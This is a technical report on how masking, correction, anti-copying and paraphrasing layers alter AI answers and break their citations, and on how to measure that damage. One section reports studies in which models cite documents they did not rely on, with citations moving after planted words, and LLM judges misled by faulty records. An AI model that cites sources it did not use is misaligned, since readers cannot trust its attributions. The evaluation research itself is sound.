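# How Redacting and Rewriting AI Answers Affects Citation Accuracy and Faithfulness to Sources

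## How a cited answer is made and what can change it afterwards

Many AI systems answer questions from documents and attach citations so that readers can check statements against their sources. Software often changes the answer after the main model writes it and before the reader sees it. It may hide a name, correct a sentence, reword a copied passage or paraphrase the whole text. This report calls each such step a layer. There are good privacy, safety and copyright reasons to use layers, but they change the text a citation is attached to, and the citation is not automatically updated to match.

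### From documents to a cited answer

The usual way to produce a cited answer is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search component finds relevant documents or passages, the system places them in a language model's prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. Google describes this process for the search tool in its Gemini models: the model determines whether a search would help answer the question, writes and runs one or more queries, and composes an answer from the results, with citations tied to particular stretches of text.

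*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers, points out that standard RAG does not by itself connect a statement to a source. Developers have to build that connection, and they do so at different stages. Of the surveyed approaches that draw on outside documents, 58% retrieve them before the model writes, and 18% let the model write first and then look for supporting sources (post-hoc citation). In most of the rest, the user supplies the documents along with the question.

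Developers also choose how much text each citation points to. OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for developers, recommends citing a block of text, such as one paragraph of a contract, because citing a whole document is imprecise and line numbers are harder for the model to get right. Schreieder and colleagues found that 43% of studies cite whole documents, 40% cite paragraphs, and 12% cite single sentences.

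An invented example shows the parts. Source A contains the sentence "Maria Lopez wrote that the drug may have contributed to two of the 41 deaths." Source B contains the sentence "The hospital stopped using the drug in June." A user asks about the drug, and the system answers:

> Maria Lopez wrote that the drug may have contributed to two of the 41 deaths. (Source A) The hospital stopped using the drug in June. (Source B)

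The answer makes two claims, which are statements that a reader can check separately. The sentence about the deaths is easier to distort because a careless edit can change or remove its named speaker, the word "may", a verb weaker than "caused", or either of two numbers.

### How the system stores a citation

A reader sees a small link after each sentence, but systems record the connection between the sentence and its source in quite different ways. What an edit will break depends on the method.

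One way to attach a citation is to write a marker into the text. In the format that OpenAI recommends, the model types the marker after the supported sentence. The marker consists of a rare opening character, the word "cite", an identifier for the source, sometimes a line range, and a closing character. A program then searches the finished text for exactly this pattern and turns each match into a link or removes it. Because the marker sits beside its claim, the text before it can get longer or shorter without breaking the citation. But if the marker's identifier contains an unexpected character, the sample program in OpenAI's guide skips the marker without raising an error, so the citation disappears and the broken marker stays in the text.

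A second format keeps citation markers out of the answer and stores the citations' positions in a separate list. When a model searches the web, OpenAI returns the answer with annotations of type url_citation. Each holds a web address, a title, and two numbers, start_index and end_index, that mark a span of the answer. With the links removed, the sentence about Maria Lopez runs from position 0 to 77 and the sentence about the hospital from 78 to 122, if the count starts at zero and each end position falls just after the last character. For uploaded files, the list instead holds a single number for each citation, which OpenAI defines as the place in the output text to insert the citation. In *How to handle file citations with the new Responses API?*, Steve, an OpenAI engineer who worked on that feature, explained that removing markers from text is "annoying and error-prone" and that positions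 let developers insert citations instead.

Positions have their own weakness because they describe one exact string. If a layer shortens the sentence about Maria Lopez, as masking a name usually does, positions 78 and 122 no longer mark the sentence about the hospital. Google uses the same kind of annotation, and its sample code uses the positions to extract the cited words from the answer. Even the worked example in Google's documentation is slightly off. The second sentence of its answer about the Euro 2024 football final ends at position 126, but the annotation gives 124, so the sample code would print the last word as "titl".

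OpenAI and Google also count citation positions differently. OpenAI defines end_index as the index of the last character of the citation, while Google's *Annotation* reference puts the end just past the segment and measures in bytes. Byte and character counts match in plain English text, but "María López" has 11 characters and takes up 13 bytes in the common UTF-8 encoding because of its accents. A layer that recalculates positions therefore has to use the right convention for each company.

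Anthropic's *Citations* feature splits each source document into sentences and returns the answer as a series of text blocks. A block that makes a claim carries a list of citations, each containing a quotation from the source (the field cited_text) and its location there, given as character positions for plain text or page numbers for a PDF. The sentence about the hospital would be its own block, with the matching sentence of Source B attached and its positions in that document, 0 to 44. Because these positions refer to the source and not the answer, a layer can rewrite the block about Maria Lopez without changing the hospital's citation, and a reader can still compare the new wording with the quoted source text. The connection is lost when a layer joins the blocks into one plain string, rewrites it and returns it, because the citations were attached to the separate blocks.

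The answer has to stay the same character for character only when citations are stored as positions in its text. When citations are markers, a rewriter has to copy each one exactly and keep it beside the right claim. When they are attached to blocks of text, the rewriter has to preserve the boundaries between blocks.

### The layers, from the smallest change to the largest

The table gives invented results for the example, without the citations. Each row is one plausible outcome of the layer, and a careful version could do better.

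| Layer | The answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Masking | {NAME} wrote that the drug may have contributed to two of the 41 deaths. The hospital stopped using the drug in June. |
| Replacement of a passage | The drug may have contributed to two of the 41 deaths. The hospital stopped using the drug in June. |
| Removal of copied text | According to Maria Lopez, two of the 41 deaths may be partly due to the drug. The hospital stopped using it in June. |
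| Paraphrase of the whole answer | The hospital withdrew the drug in June after Lopez tied it to two deaths. |
| Blocking (for comparison) | This answer is not available. |

Masking replaces a detected item with a label and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers it in Bedrock Guardrails, and *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* lists the types of item that customers can choose to mask. The list includes names and web addresses, so masking can alter a citation's link as well as the claim.

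A layer can also find a faulty passage and replace it with a new one. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* has a correction feature, still in preview, that does this by comparing the answer with the source documents. If the answer gives a patient's name as Kevin and the source gives it as Jane, the feature changes the name to Jane. It can also delete a sentence unrelated to the sources, according to *Microsoft Launches New Correction Capability to Reduce AI Hallucinations*, from the trade outlet Maginative. This layer has the advantage of reading the sources and aiming to bring the answer closer to them, but it can still lose information, as one of Microsoft's own examples shows. The source gives an interest rate of 4.5% "as of July 2024", and the draft answer gives 5%. The corrected answer, "The interest rate is 4.5%.", has the right number but omits the date, so the reader can't tell how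 old the figure is.

An anti-copying layer checks an answer for wording that matches protected works. Microsoft sells a detector that flags more than 200 characters copied verbatim from a news article as harmful, and the customer's platform then blocks or revises the text. BloomScrub, a research system described by Zhang, Yu and colleagues in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025), both detects and rewrites copied text. It compares overlapping 25-character pieces of the answer with a compact index of the protected texts and joins neighbouring matches into longer quotations. If a quotation reaches the length limit, the system gives a language model the answer and a list of quotations to reword, then checks the new version. If long quotations remain after a set number of rounds, the system can refuse to answer.

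The limit matters a lot for cited answers because they tend to stay close to their sources. Zhang and colleagues evaluated limits of 50 and 100 characters. The sentence about Maria Lopez copies 77 characters from Source A, so if Source A were among the protected texts, the 50-character limit would trigger a rewrite and the 100-character limit would not. The rewriter returns the entire answer, so the sentence about the hospital can change too.

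Paraphrasing a whole answer can change anything in it, including the order of the sentences and the boundaries between them. The purpose may be to simplify the language, change the tone or make the answer safer. In *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026), for example, a second model rewrites an answer that scores badly, and the system then scores it again. The paraphrase in the table reads well but is the worst of the versions shown. It omits the "may" and the total of 41, and the word "after" suggests that the hospital reacted to Lopez, which neither source supports.

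Blocking replaces the answer with a fixed message. For much harmful content, it is the realistic alternative to rewriting. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists masking only for sensitive information, so for anything else the customer can only block the text or record what the filter found. A blocked answer contains no misplaced citations or false claims, but it is of no use to the person who asked, so a layer that edits answers may be better than blocking even if it damages some citations.

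### Accuracy and two kinds of faithfulness

Writers on this subject use "accurate", "correct" and "faithful" loosely, and often for different things. Three properties need to stay apart.

A citation is accurate if the cited source supports the claim it is attached to. The sentence "The hospital stopped using the drug in June" is accurately cited if it links to Source B, which supports it. Linking it to Source A, which does not, would make the citation inaccurate without changing whether the sentence is true.

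Source faithfulness is whether an answer keeps its source's content, speaker and degree of certainty. Suppose an answer says "Somebody wrote that the drug may have contributed to some of the deaths", with a link to Source A. The citation is accurate because Source A entails the sentence, meaning that the sentence must be true if the source is. But the sentence reports its source poorly, because it replaces Lopez with "somebody" and omits both numbers.

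Citation faithfulness concerns whether the model relied on the cited source to produce its answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use the question "What is the capital of Germany?" A model may know from its training that the answer is Berlin, write that, and then cite a retrieved document that happens to agree. The citation is accurate, but the document did not influence the answer. They consider a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally influenced the statement. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations lacked this reliance, as do post-hoc citations by design, since they are added after the answer is written.

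Wallat and colleagues studied the model's own citations, with no rewriting afterwards. A layer that rewrites the answer cannot change where the original claim came from, but it adds new words, and if it never received Source A, those words cannot have come from Source A. If the paraphrase adds a detail, the citation beside it was chosen for the original sentence, which did not contain that detail.

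### Four ways the connection fails

The simplest failure is losing a citation while keeping the claim it supported. *ReadingMachine* (Morrissey, 2026) describes a system that reads a large collection of documents and writes a synthesis, which a language model then revises repeatedly to add points it had left out. Before Morrissey added a repair step, about a third of the citations were missing from the final text. The suspected cause is that models tend to write readable paragraphs, which seldom carry many citations. The case shows that citations can be lost when a model revises a text to improve it. However, the figure comes from one author's account of one system, and the task was literature synthesis, so it is not an estimate for question answering.

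A citation can also end up on the wrong claim when positions shift, or when a rewriter swaps two sentences but leaves the markers where they were. Merging causes a milder form of this problem. If the paraphrase in the table ended with links to both sources, a reader could not tell which source was meant to support the date and which the deaths, and a program that only counts links would not detect the problem.

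In the third failure, the citation stays in place but the claim changes so that the source no longer supports it. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts such errors in scientific writing into nine categories, most of which are easy to reproduce with the invented answer. "Three of the 41 deaths" is a numeric error, "Mario Lopez" is an entity error, and "did not contribute" is an opposite. "Drugs of this kind may have contributed" is an over-generalization. A sentence that adds an apology from the hospital has only partial evidence. Another category is tortured phrases, which are clumsy paraphrases such as "human-made consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". A dropped "may" has no category of its own, although a rewriter can easily lose the word.

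Most of the errors in their collection of 1,453 citations were made by deliberately distorting correct ones, so the counts can't be used to estimate how often each kind occurs in practice. Human authors' citations are not an error-free baseline. Liu and colleagues cite a 2015 review of the medical literature that found a total quotation error rate of 25.4%. Some of the errors in a rewritten answer may therefore have been there before any layer changed it.

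Finally, a claim can remain true and correctly cited even though the reader can no longer check it. Suppose a layer masks both Maria Lopez's name and Source A's web address. The sentence still has its citation, but the reader does not know who wrote the statement and cannot open the document to find out. A list of everything the system read is a weak substitute. OpenAI provides one for web searches and notes that it is often longer than the list of citations, so the reader would have to go through pages that may be unrelated to the claim.

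## How to measure whether a layer damages citations

A layer damages a citation when the source supported the claim before the layer ran but not afterwards, or when the citation no longer leads to that source. To measure the damage, an evaluator needs to judge support reliably in both versions of the answer. Much of the research on judging citations builds on a 2021 test that uses human judges. Comparing the two versions is mostly record-keeping, but doing it carelessly can hide much of the damage.

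### From human judgement to an automatic score

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) had human judges put "According to P" in front of a sentence, where P is the source passage, and decide whether an ordinary reader would agree with the result. "According to Source B, the hospital stopped using the drug in June" passes, but "According to Source A, the drug caused two deaths" fails because Source A only reports Lopez's view that the drug may have contributed. They call a sentence that passes Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. The test doesn't check whether the source is right, so a false claim can pass if the source makes it.

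Judges can only apply the test to a sentence with a clear meaning. In one example, a system answers a question about the musician George Harrison with "he was 25 years old", which on its own could be about anybody. The earlier questions show that it means Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out, so judges compare that fuller statement with the source. They first decide whether they can interpret the sentence, and only then whether the source supports it. Judges follow the same steps for an edited answer. If a layer deletes the sentence that introduces a drug, "The hospital stopped using it in June" becomes unclear even though the layer didn't change it, so judges have to see the whole answer each time.

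Some cases remain hard to judge. For example, a source may give the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and an answer may say the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the judge has to know that these films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the cinema versions. Rashkin and colleagues reported moderate to high agreement between trained judges, which is good for a task like this, but some disagreement is normal.

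Human judging is slow and expensive. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) replaces human judges with an entailment model, a program that takes two texts and outputs 1 if the first entails the second and 0 otherwise. In the paper's benchmark, ALCE, each sentence of an answer is a claim and each source is a 100-word passage. ALCE calculates two scores.

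Citation recall is the share of an answer's claims that their citations fully support. A claim counts as fully supported if it has at least one citation and its cited passages, joined together, entail it.

Citation precision measures how many citations are useful. ALCE calls a citation irrelevant if two conditions both hold: its passage alone does not entail the claim, and the claim's other cited passages entail it without any help. A citation scores 1 if its claim has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. The answer's precision is the average over its citations. If φ stands for the entailment model, s for a claim, C for its set of cited passages and c for one of them, the definitions are:

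> recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1; otherwise 0
>
> c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

The table works through an invented answer with four claims, using the same Sources A and B as before.

| Claim | Cited sources | Recall | Precise citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Maria Lopez wrote that the drug may have contributed to two of the 41 deaths. | A | 1 | 1 of 1 |
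| 2. The hospital stopped using the drug in June. | A, B | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| 3. Lopez wrote that the drug may have contributed to two deaths, and the hospital stopped using it in June. | A, B | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| 4. The drug caused two deaths. | A | 0 | 0 of 1 |

Three of the four claims are fully supported, so recall is 75%. Four of the six citations are precise, so precision is 67%. Claims 2 and 3 both cite Sources A and B. Source B alone supports claim 2, so its citation to Source A is irrelevant. Claim 3 needs both sources, so both citations count as precise.

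ALCE agreed with human annotators on 85.1% of recall judgements and 77.6% of precision judgements. Agreement on precision is lower partly because the formula ignores partial support. Suppose a third source contained both facts in claim 3, and the answer cited it alongside Source B. The third source would support the whole sentence and Source B only its second half, so ALCE would mark Source B as irrelevant, although many careful writers would cite it. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a real case of this kind and proposes scoring the smaller claims inside a sentence separately. It also points out that several passages joined together can exceed the entailment model's input limit, which may cause the model to miss evidence.

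The ALCE results are now out of date, but they show why an evaluator needs to score answers before the layer changes them. On one set of questions, about half the answers from the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 lacked full support.

### What CiteEval changed

By 2025, most citation evaluation still relied on entailment. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argued in *CiteEval* that entailment is a poor proxy for what people want from a citation. In one example, an answer about Newton's first law cites the script of a science-fiction film. Because the script entails the claim, the citation gets a perfect score, even if a physics book is among the retrieved documents. Entailment scores can also be too low. A source that partly supports a claim gets zero for precision, even when no better source exists and the reader would want it.

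CiteEval's judge receives the question, the whole answer, and everything the system retrieved, and rates the citations of each statement from 1 to 5. It excludes statements that need no citation, such as a sentence that repeats the question or does arithmetic on earlier sentences. Human annotators traced 87.0% of the statements in the test answers to retrieved documents and 9.3% to earlier parts of the answer. Most of the rest came from the model's own knowledge.

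For single statements, the new ratings had a correlation of 0.731 with human ratings, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.409 for ALCE's recall score. Some of this gain may come from the judge model rather than the new principles, since an entailment-style recall score reached 0.607 using GPT-4o instead of ALCE's older, smaller model.

A test of a layer has to count every statement that needs a citation, including those without one. If it counts only cited statements, a layer that strips the citation from a claim also removes that claim from the score, so the lost citation is not penalized. In CiteEval, Xu and colleagues scored LongCite-9B, a model trained to answer with citations, both ways. It scored 0.843 out of 1 when they counted only cited statements and 0.564 when they counted all that needed citations. On average, 43.5% of its statements had no citation.

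### The right document and the right passage

A citation can lead to the right document without showing the reader where the evidence is. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) scored the cited documents and the quoted passages separately. They asked models to follow each claim with a document identifier and a word-for-word quotation of the supporting passage, then compared both with reference answers on three sets of questions. Each score is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 100.

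The models scored higher for documents than for passages in every setting where the researchers scored both. On biomedical questions, the open model Qwen3-8B scored 58.1 for documents and 6.2 for passages when it worked from instructions alone. Gemma-3-12B scored 36.6 and 28.8. Part of the gap comes from the scoring. A document identifier is either right or wrong, but a quotation loses points for every word that differs from the reference, so a different passage that supports the claim equally well would score badly. Aligning slightly inaccurate quotations with the closest text in the source sometimes helped a lot, raising Qwen's passage score on general-knowledge questions from 12.8 to 61.9. These models are small, so their scores do not show how well the strongest current models do.

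When testing a layer, it is better to compare each claim with the passage that supports it than with the whole source. If a rewriter changes "two of the 41 deaths" to "three of the 41 deaths", a check that only confirms the citation still leads to Source A will pass, and a loose comparison with a long document may pass too. A comparison with the one sentence that gives the number is more likely to detect the error. The evaluator should save that passage before the layer runs, because it is harder to find from a reworded claim.

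### Whether the model used the source

None of these scores can measure whether the model relied on the source it cites. Wallat and colleagues tested this with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere built for answering from documents. They gave it real search questions with five retrieved passages each. After the model answered, they added a short phrase it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different document and asked the question again to see whether the model would now cite that document. A bare phrase doesn't support any claim, so a model that relies on the content of its sources has no reason to cite the altered document.

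Command R+ cited the altered document in 57% of cases when it had judged that document relevant but had not cited it, and in 55% when it had cited the document for something else, compared with 12% for a random document. These percentages cover only the cases in which the model repeated the original statement, which happened 63–70% of the time. The 57% is therefore how often planted words led one model to cite a document. It suggests that shallow word matching is common, but it does not directly measure how often citations in ordinary answers are unfaithful.

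*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found lower rates. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words of the answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The answer stayed the same, but the citation moved to the cartoon summary. Across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9.1% to 14.8% of citations moved, compared with 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The studies used different models, instructions and scoring rules, so the drop from 57% does not show that models have improved.

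Their main contribution is a control that measures how often the model would have cited the document without the planted words. In one comparison, the researchers chose only documents that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer, so the citation rate before the planting was 100%. Afterwards, 79–90% of these documents still had a citation somewhere in the answer, which doesn't show that the planted words caused the citations. A stricter count, of whether the model now cites the document for the particular claim, does show an effect, of 11 to 20 percentage points. They also tested three models trained further with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully, and one did slightly worse on one set of questions.

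Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that, once the words are in the altered document, a model that cites it may instead be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check cases by hand to see how often this happened. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) studies how a model produces citations internally, which may eventually test reliance more directly. Since a layer cannot change where the original claim came from, someone testing a layer needs to run the planting test only on the main model, and the before-and-after comparison can focus on support.

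### When the judge is wrong

Language models now do much of the judging, and the information they receive can mislead them. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether judges detect that an answer cites a document that a newer one has replaced. The study used 48 replacements from the RFC series, which contains the internet's technical standards. Each judge received the question, the answer, and both documents' titles, dates and abstracts. In some runs it also received a line from a record of which documents were still in force.

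With a correct record, each judge caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. The researchers then removed half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated documents as current. The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught.

| Judge | Texts only | Texts and faulty record | Texts, faulty record and a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
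| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge had the evidence, yet did worse with the record than without it. When the line was changed from "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, the judges still missed cases they had caught without the record. A warning helped three of the judges a lot, but it brought back false alarms. With the warning, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 documents that later ones had updated but not replaced. It had flagged none of them with the faulty record and no warning.

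The experiment was about outdated documents, not whether sources support individual claims, so it is indirect evidence here. Still, a layer can easily produce a similar record, such as a list of its edits or a note that it has checked the citations. It would be safer to give the judge only the answer and the source passages, without the layer's account of its work or the verdict on the earlier version.

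The amount of editing around a change can also affect whether a model judge approves it. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) describes an experiment in which four language models judged the same change of certainty, once as a single edit and once inside a broader rewrite. One change replaced "often" with "always" in the sentence "We often mistake familiarity for understanding". DeepSeek rejected the single edit but approved the broader rewrite, even though its explanation mentioned a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". Wrong approvals were 23 percentage points more common in the rewrites for the least affected model and 60 points more common for the most affected.

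A judge with this weakness will be more lenient with a paraphraser, which changes every word, than with a masking layer, which changes one, so the paraphraser may look safer than it is. In the experiment, a checklist cut wrong approvals by 24 to 76 points, but Gemma still approved 19 of 80 altered passages with it. An evaluator should have people check a sample of the verdicts for each layer, including claims that the automatic judge passed.

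### The paired test

The best way to isolate a layer's effect is to follow each claim through it. The evaluator saves the original answer and the exact source passages, splits the answer into claims and scores each claim against the passages. After the layer has run, the evaluator finds what became of each claim and scores the new wording against the saved passages rather than fetching the sources again, because a web page may have changed in the meantime.

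This comparison shows whether the source still supports the wording. It misses a citation that has moved to the wrong claim, so the evaluator also has to check which source each sentence now links to. If the sentence about the hospital is intact but now links to Source A, the saved passage still supports it, and only the second check finds the error.

In a hypothetical set of 200 claims, 160 have support before the layer runs. Afterwards, 30 of those have lost it and 8 of the other 40 have gained it. We assume for now that every claim survives in some form.

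| | Supported after | Unsupported after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported before | 130 | 30 | 160 |
| Unsupported before | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 138 | 62 | 200 |

The overall score falls from 80% to 69%, a net loss of 22 claims. But the layer broke 30 claims, or 19% of those that had been sound. The net figure hides part of this damage because 8 other claims became sound, which doesn't help a reader who relies on one of the 30. An evaluator can count the 30 losses only by scoring the same claims with and without the layer, since scoring a different set of answers for each condition gives only the two totals.

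Pairing also makes it easier to tell a real effect from chance. Shah and colleagues used the exact McNemar test, which depends only on how the changed items divide between repaired and broken. Here 38 claims changed, and they split 30 to 8. If the layer were as likely to repair a claim as to break one, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 2,000 trials.

That calculation treats the claims as independent, but one bad paraphrase can break five claims in the same answer. Khan and Bhuyan handled the same problem by resampling whole questions instead of single claims. A program draws questions at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until it has a new set of the original size. It recalculates the result, repeats the process 2,000 times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If a few answers account for most of the 30 losses, this range will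 be wide.

The judge's own errors can also produce apparent losses and gains, because a judge may accept one wording and reject another that means the same. One remedy, suggested by Khan and Bhuyan's control, is to include harmless edits that people have confirmed leave the meaning intact and count how often the verdict changes anyway. If harmless edits to the same 160 sound claims produced 6 apparent losses, the best estimate of the layer's own damage would be closer to 24 losses than to 30.

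### Deleted and added claims

An evaluation should count removed claims separately, because deletion can raise both ALCE scores. In the answer with four claims, deleting claim 4 raises recall from 75% to 100% and precision from 67% to 80%. This improves the answer because claim 4 was wrong. But a layer that deleted everything except claim 1 would score 100% on both measures even though it also removed two sound claims.

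Deletions can also inflate the score in the larger case. If the layer had deleted 10 of the 30 lost claims instead of rewording them badly, a score calculated from the remaining 190 claims would be 138 out of 190, or 73%. That looks better than 69%, but the reader has no more sound claims. Keeping all 200 original claims in the denominator prevents this. The evaluator can then report how many sound claims the layer broke, how many it deleted, and how many unsupported claims it deleted, which counts in the layer's favor.

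Claims that the layer adds have no earlier version, so they can't enter the paired comparison and need a separate score against the same sources. If the layer splits or merges claims, the evaluator should check whether the new text still states each original claim with a citation that supports it.

### How to read a masked name

After masking, the example answer contains the sentence "{NAME} wrote that the drug may have contributed to two of the 41 deaths." An entailment model may treat {NAME} as a name that does not appear in Source A and mark the claim as unsupported. Every masked claim would then count as damaged, and the test would measure little more than how often the layer ran.

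The obvious fix, reading {NAME} as "a person", is too generous for a paired test, although it matches how the sentence looks to the reader and Source A supports it. Suppose the original answer had said "Mario Lopez", which Source A does not support. Once the layer hides the name, the claim becomes "a person wrote", which Source A does support. The test then records an improvement, even though the layer only hid the error.

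Checking the claim twice is better. First, the checker puts the original name back in place of the label and tests the whole sentence. This shows whether the rest of the claim survived, while still counting "Mario Lopez" as an error. Then the checker reads the label as "a person" and tests the sentence as the reader sees it. If the sentence about Maria Lopez passes both checks, its citation is still accurate and only her identity is lost, which the evaluator can count separately as intended masking.

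For the second reading, a person must still be able to interpret the sentence, which is the first stage of the human test. "{NAME} told {NAME} that {NAME} had approved the drug" fails at that stage unless the labels distinguish the people. Restoring the names also gives the checker the data that the layer was meant to hide, so the checker has to run where the system already has permission to use that data.

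### Why support is not enough

A layer can score perfectly on support by making an answer vague, as in the earlier example that began "Somebody wrote". Some of the 8 gains in the paired test could also have come from the layer removing the wrong detail without replacing it.

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, dealt with this problem when they built a system that finds sources for a model's text and edits the text to agree with them. They pointed out that an editor could get a perfect support score by throwing the text away and pasting in any retrieved document, since every document supports itself. Their solution was to score preservation as well. One part of that score counts the single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the original into the revision:

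> preservation = 1 − (number of character edits ÷ length of the original), with a minimum of 0

They multiply the result by 1 if human judges find that the revision completely preserves the original intent, and by 0 otherwise. They combine support and preservation with the harmonic mean (twice the product of the two scores divided by their sum), which stays low if either score is low. A revision with a support score of 1 and a preservation score of 0.2 gets 0.33, while an ordinary average would give 0.6.

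The human part is necessary because counting characters can score a harmful edit slightly higher than a required one, as the example shows. The sentence about Maria Lopez has 77 characters. Replacing her name with {NAME} takes 11 edits and gives a preservation score of 0.86. Changing "may have contributed" to "contributed" states a possibility as fact, but it takes 9 edits and scores 0.88.

The character count also penalizes anti-copying layers for changing the wording, which they are meant to do, and a good paraphrase may share few characters with the original. For such layers, it makes more sense to check whether the new claim entails the old one. "Somebody wrote" does not entail "Maria Lopez wrote", so the vague version fails. A faithful paraphrase passes, and so does a masked sentence once the checker has put the name back. For claims that fail, the developer can use a list of the details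 that changed, such as speaker, number or date, to see what to fix. A separate measure of certainty distortion can catch a missing "may".

### What studies of layers have measured so far

No published study appears to have compared citation quality before and after a redaction or safety layer, at least among preprints, where most of this research first appears. Companies may have run such tests privately.

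Bodea, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2026) ran the closest study for redaction, *A Case Study on the Impact of Anonymization Along the RAG Pipeline*. They had GPT-4o mini summarize 800 documents (news articles, Enron emails and European Court of Human Rights cases), then anonymized the summaries and compared them with the originals. The design is already paired, but the instructions did not ask for citations, and the researchers measured similarity of wording and meaning, fluency and privacy.

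One of their measures, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, and identical texts score 1. Summaries with labels in place of names and other personal details scored 0.89 to 0.94, while summaries with invented replacements scored 0.61 to 0.74. Labels left most of the wording unchanged, which is good for citations. But a high score doesn't show that the claims kept their support, because the sentence about Maria Lopez would score 0.93 after losing its "may have".

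Verma and colleagues conducted the closest safety study, scoring answers on eight qualities before and after rewriting them. One quality, accountability, covers whether an answer names its sources, whether others can audit it, and whether it acknowledges the role of AI. Accountability scores fell after rewriting, while safety and privacy scores rose the most. The fall is consistent with rewriting that removes attributions, but the score combines all three criteria, and the researchers did not compare any claim with a source.

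## Masking names, links and other identifiers

Masking changes fewer words than any other layer that edits an answer. In a cited answer, however, it often hides the name of whoever made a statement. Even a short replacement also shifts every stored citation position after it.

### How a masking filter works

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails is a well-documented example. Customers can attach a guardrail to a model call, an agent or a query to a collection of documents, according to AWS's *Use cases for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. The guardrail's filter for personal data then works in four steps.

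1. **Detect.** A machine-learning model reads the text and marks any item that seems to belong to one of 31 built-in types, such as NAME, EMAIL or URL. Customers can add patterns of their own, for example for booking numbers.
2. **Choose an action.** For each type, the customer has decided whether the filter should block the whole text, mask the item, or only report it. The setting for users' questions can differ from the setting for answers.
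3. **Replace.** If the action is masking, the filter puts the type in braces where the item was, so "Maria Lopez" becomes {NAME}.
4. **Return the text.** The application receives the masked answer. It can also receive a trace, which is a record of what the filter found. The trace contains the original name, and AWS explains that this is deliberate, so that the application can use the result for its own logic.

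The detector leaves some details in cited text visible. It doesn't treat a title as part of a name, so "Dr. Maria Lopez" becomes "Dr. {NAME}". It doesn't mask a person's name inside an organization's name, so "Maria Lopez Institute" would stay. It also doesn't mask dates, except bank card expiry dates, so "in June" stays.

Detection also depends on context, and AWS advises customers not to submit single words or short phrases. When an answer consists of separate blocks, each with a citation, masking them one at a time preserves their boundaries but gives the detector less text around each name, so it may miss more names.

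### When the masked item identifies the source

The customer turns masking on for a whole type of identifier, such as names, so a filter meant to hide patients' names will also hide Maria Lopez's, even if it is on the cover of the report that the answer cites. The citation is still accurate, but the reader no longer knows whether a pharmacologist, a journalist or the manufacturer's lawyer wrote the report. That matters a lot when the claim is as hedged as "may have contributed".

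If the model includes a web address in its answer, a URL filter replaces it with {URL}, and the reader has no link to click. If the application keeps addresses in a separate list, or builds each link from a short source identifier, the answer's text contains no address for the filter to replace.

Custom patterns can also damage identifiers. Suppose a hotel company masks booking numbers made of two letters and six digits, and its document identifiers have the same format. The filter would mask the document identifier inside a citation marker, and the program that turns markers into links could no longer find the document.

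### A masked answer beside an unmasked source

AWS's *Knowledge Bases for Amazon Bedrock now lets you configure Guardrails* (2024) describes the guardrails added to its document-search service as acting on the input to the model and the content that the model generates. According to a longer AWS guide, *Protect sensitive data in RAG applications with Amazon Bedrock*, the guardrail checks the user's question, the system retrieves passages, the model writes an answer from them, and the guardrail checks the answer. Developers can have the guardrail check the retrieved passages too, but only if they run retrieval as a separate step. For agents, the filter doesn't evaluate what a tool returns to the model, so passages that an agent finds through a search tool reach the model unmasked.

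Many applications show the cited passage next to the answer. The reader may see "{NAME} wrote that the drug may have contributed" in the answer and "Maria Lopez wrote that the drug may have contributed" in the passage. This helps the reader check the claim, but it also reveals the name that the mask was meant to hide. The application could mask the displayed passage as well, but then the passage is no longer an exact quotation, and a reader who opens the full document will still find the name. Masking the documents before the model processes them avoids the mismatch but changes the model's input.

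AWS also describes a design that masks answers according to the user's role. Administrators, such as doctors, see the full answer, while other staff see a masked version. The search also returns only documents that the user's role permits. But the masked and unmasked versions of an answer differ in length, so one stored list of citation positions can't be right for both.

### How one mask moves every later citation

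Masking most easily breaks citations that are stored as character positions in the answer's text. Replacing "Maria Lopez" (11 characters) with "{NAME}" (6 characters) moves everything after the name 5 characters toward the start. The sentence about the hospital moves from positions 78–122 to 73–117.

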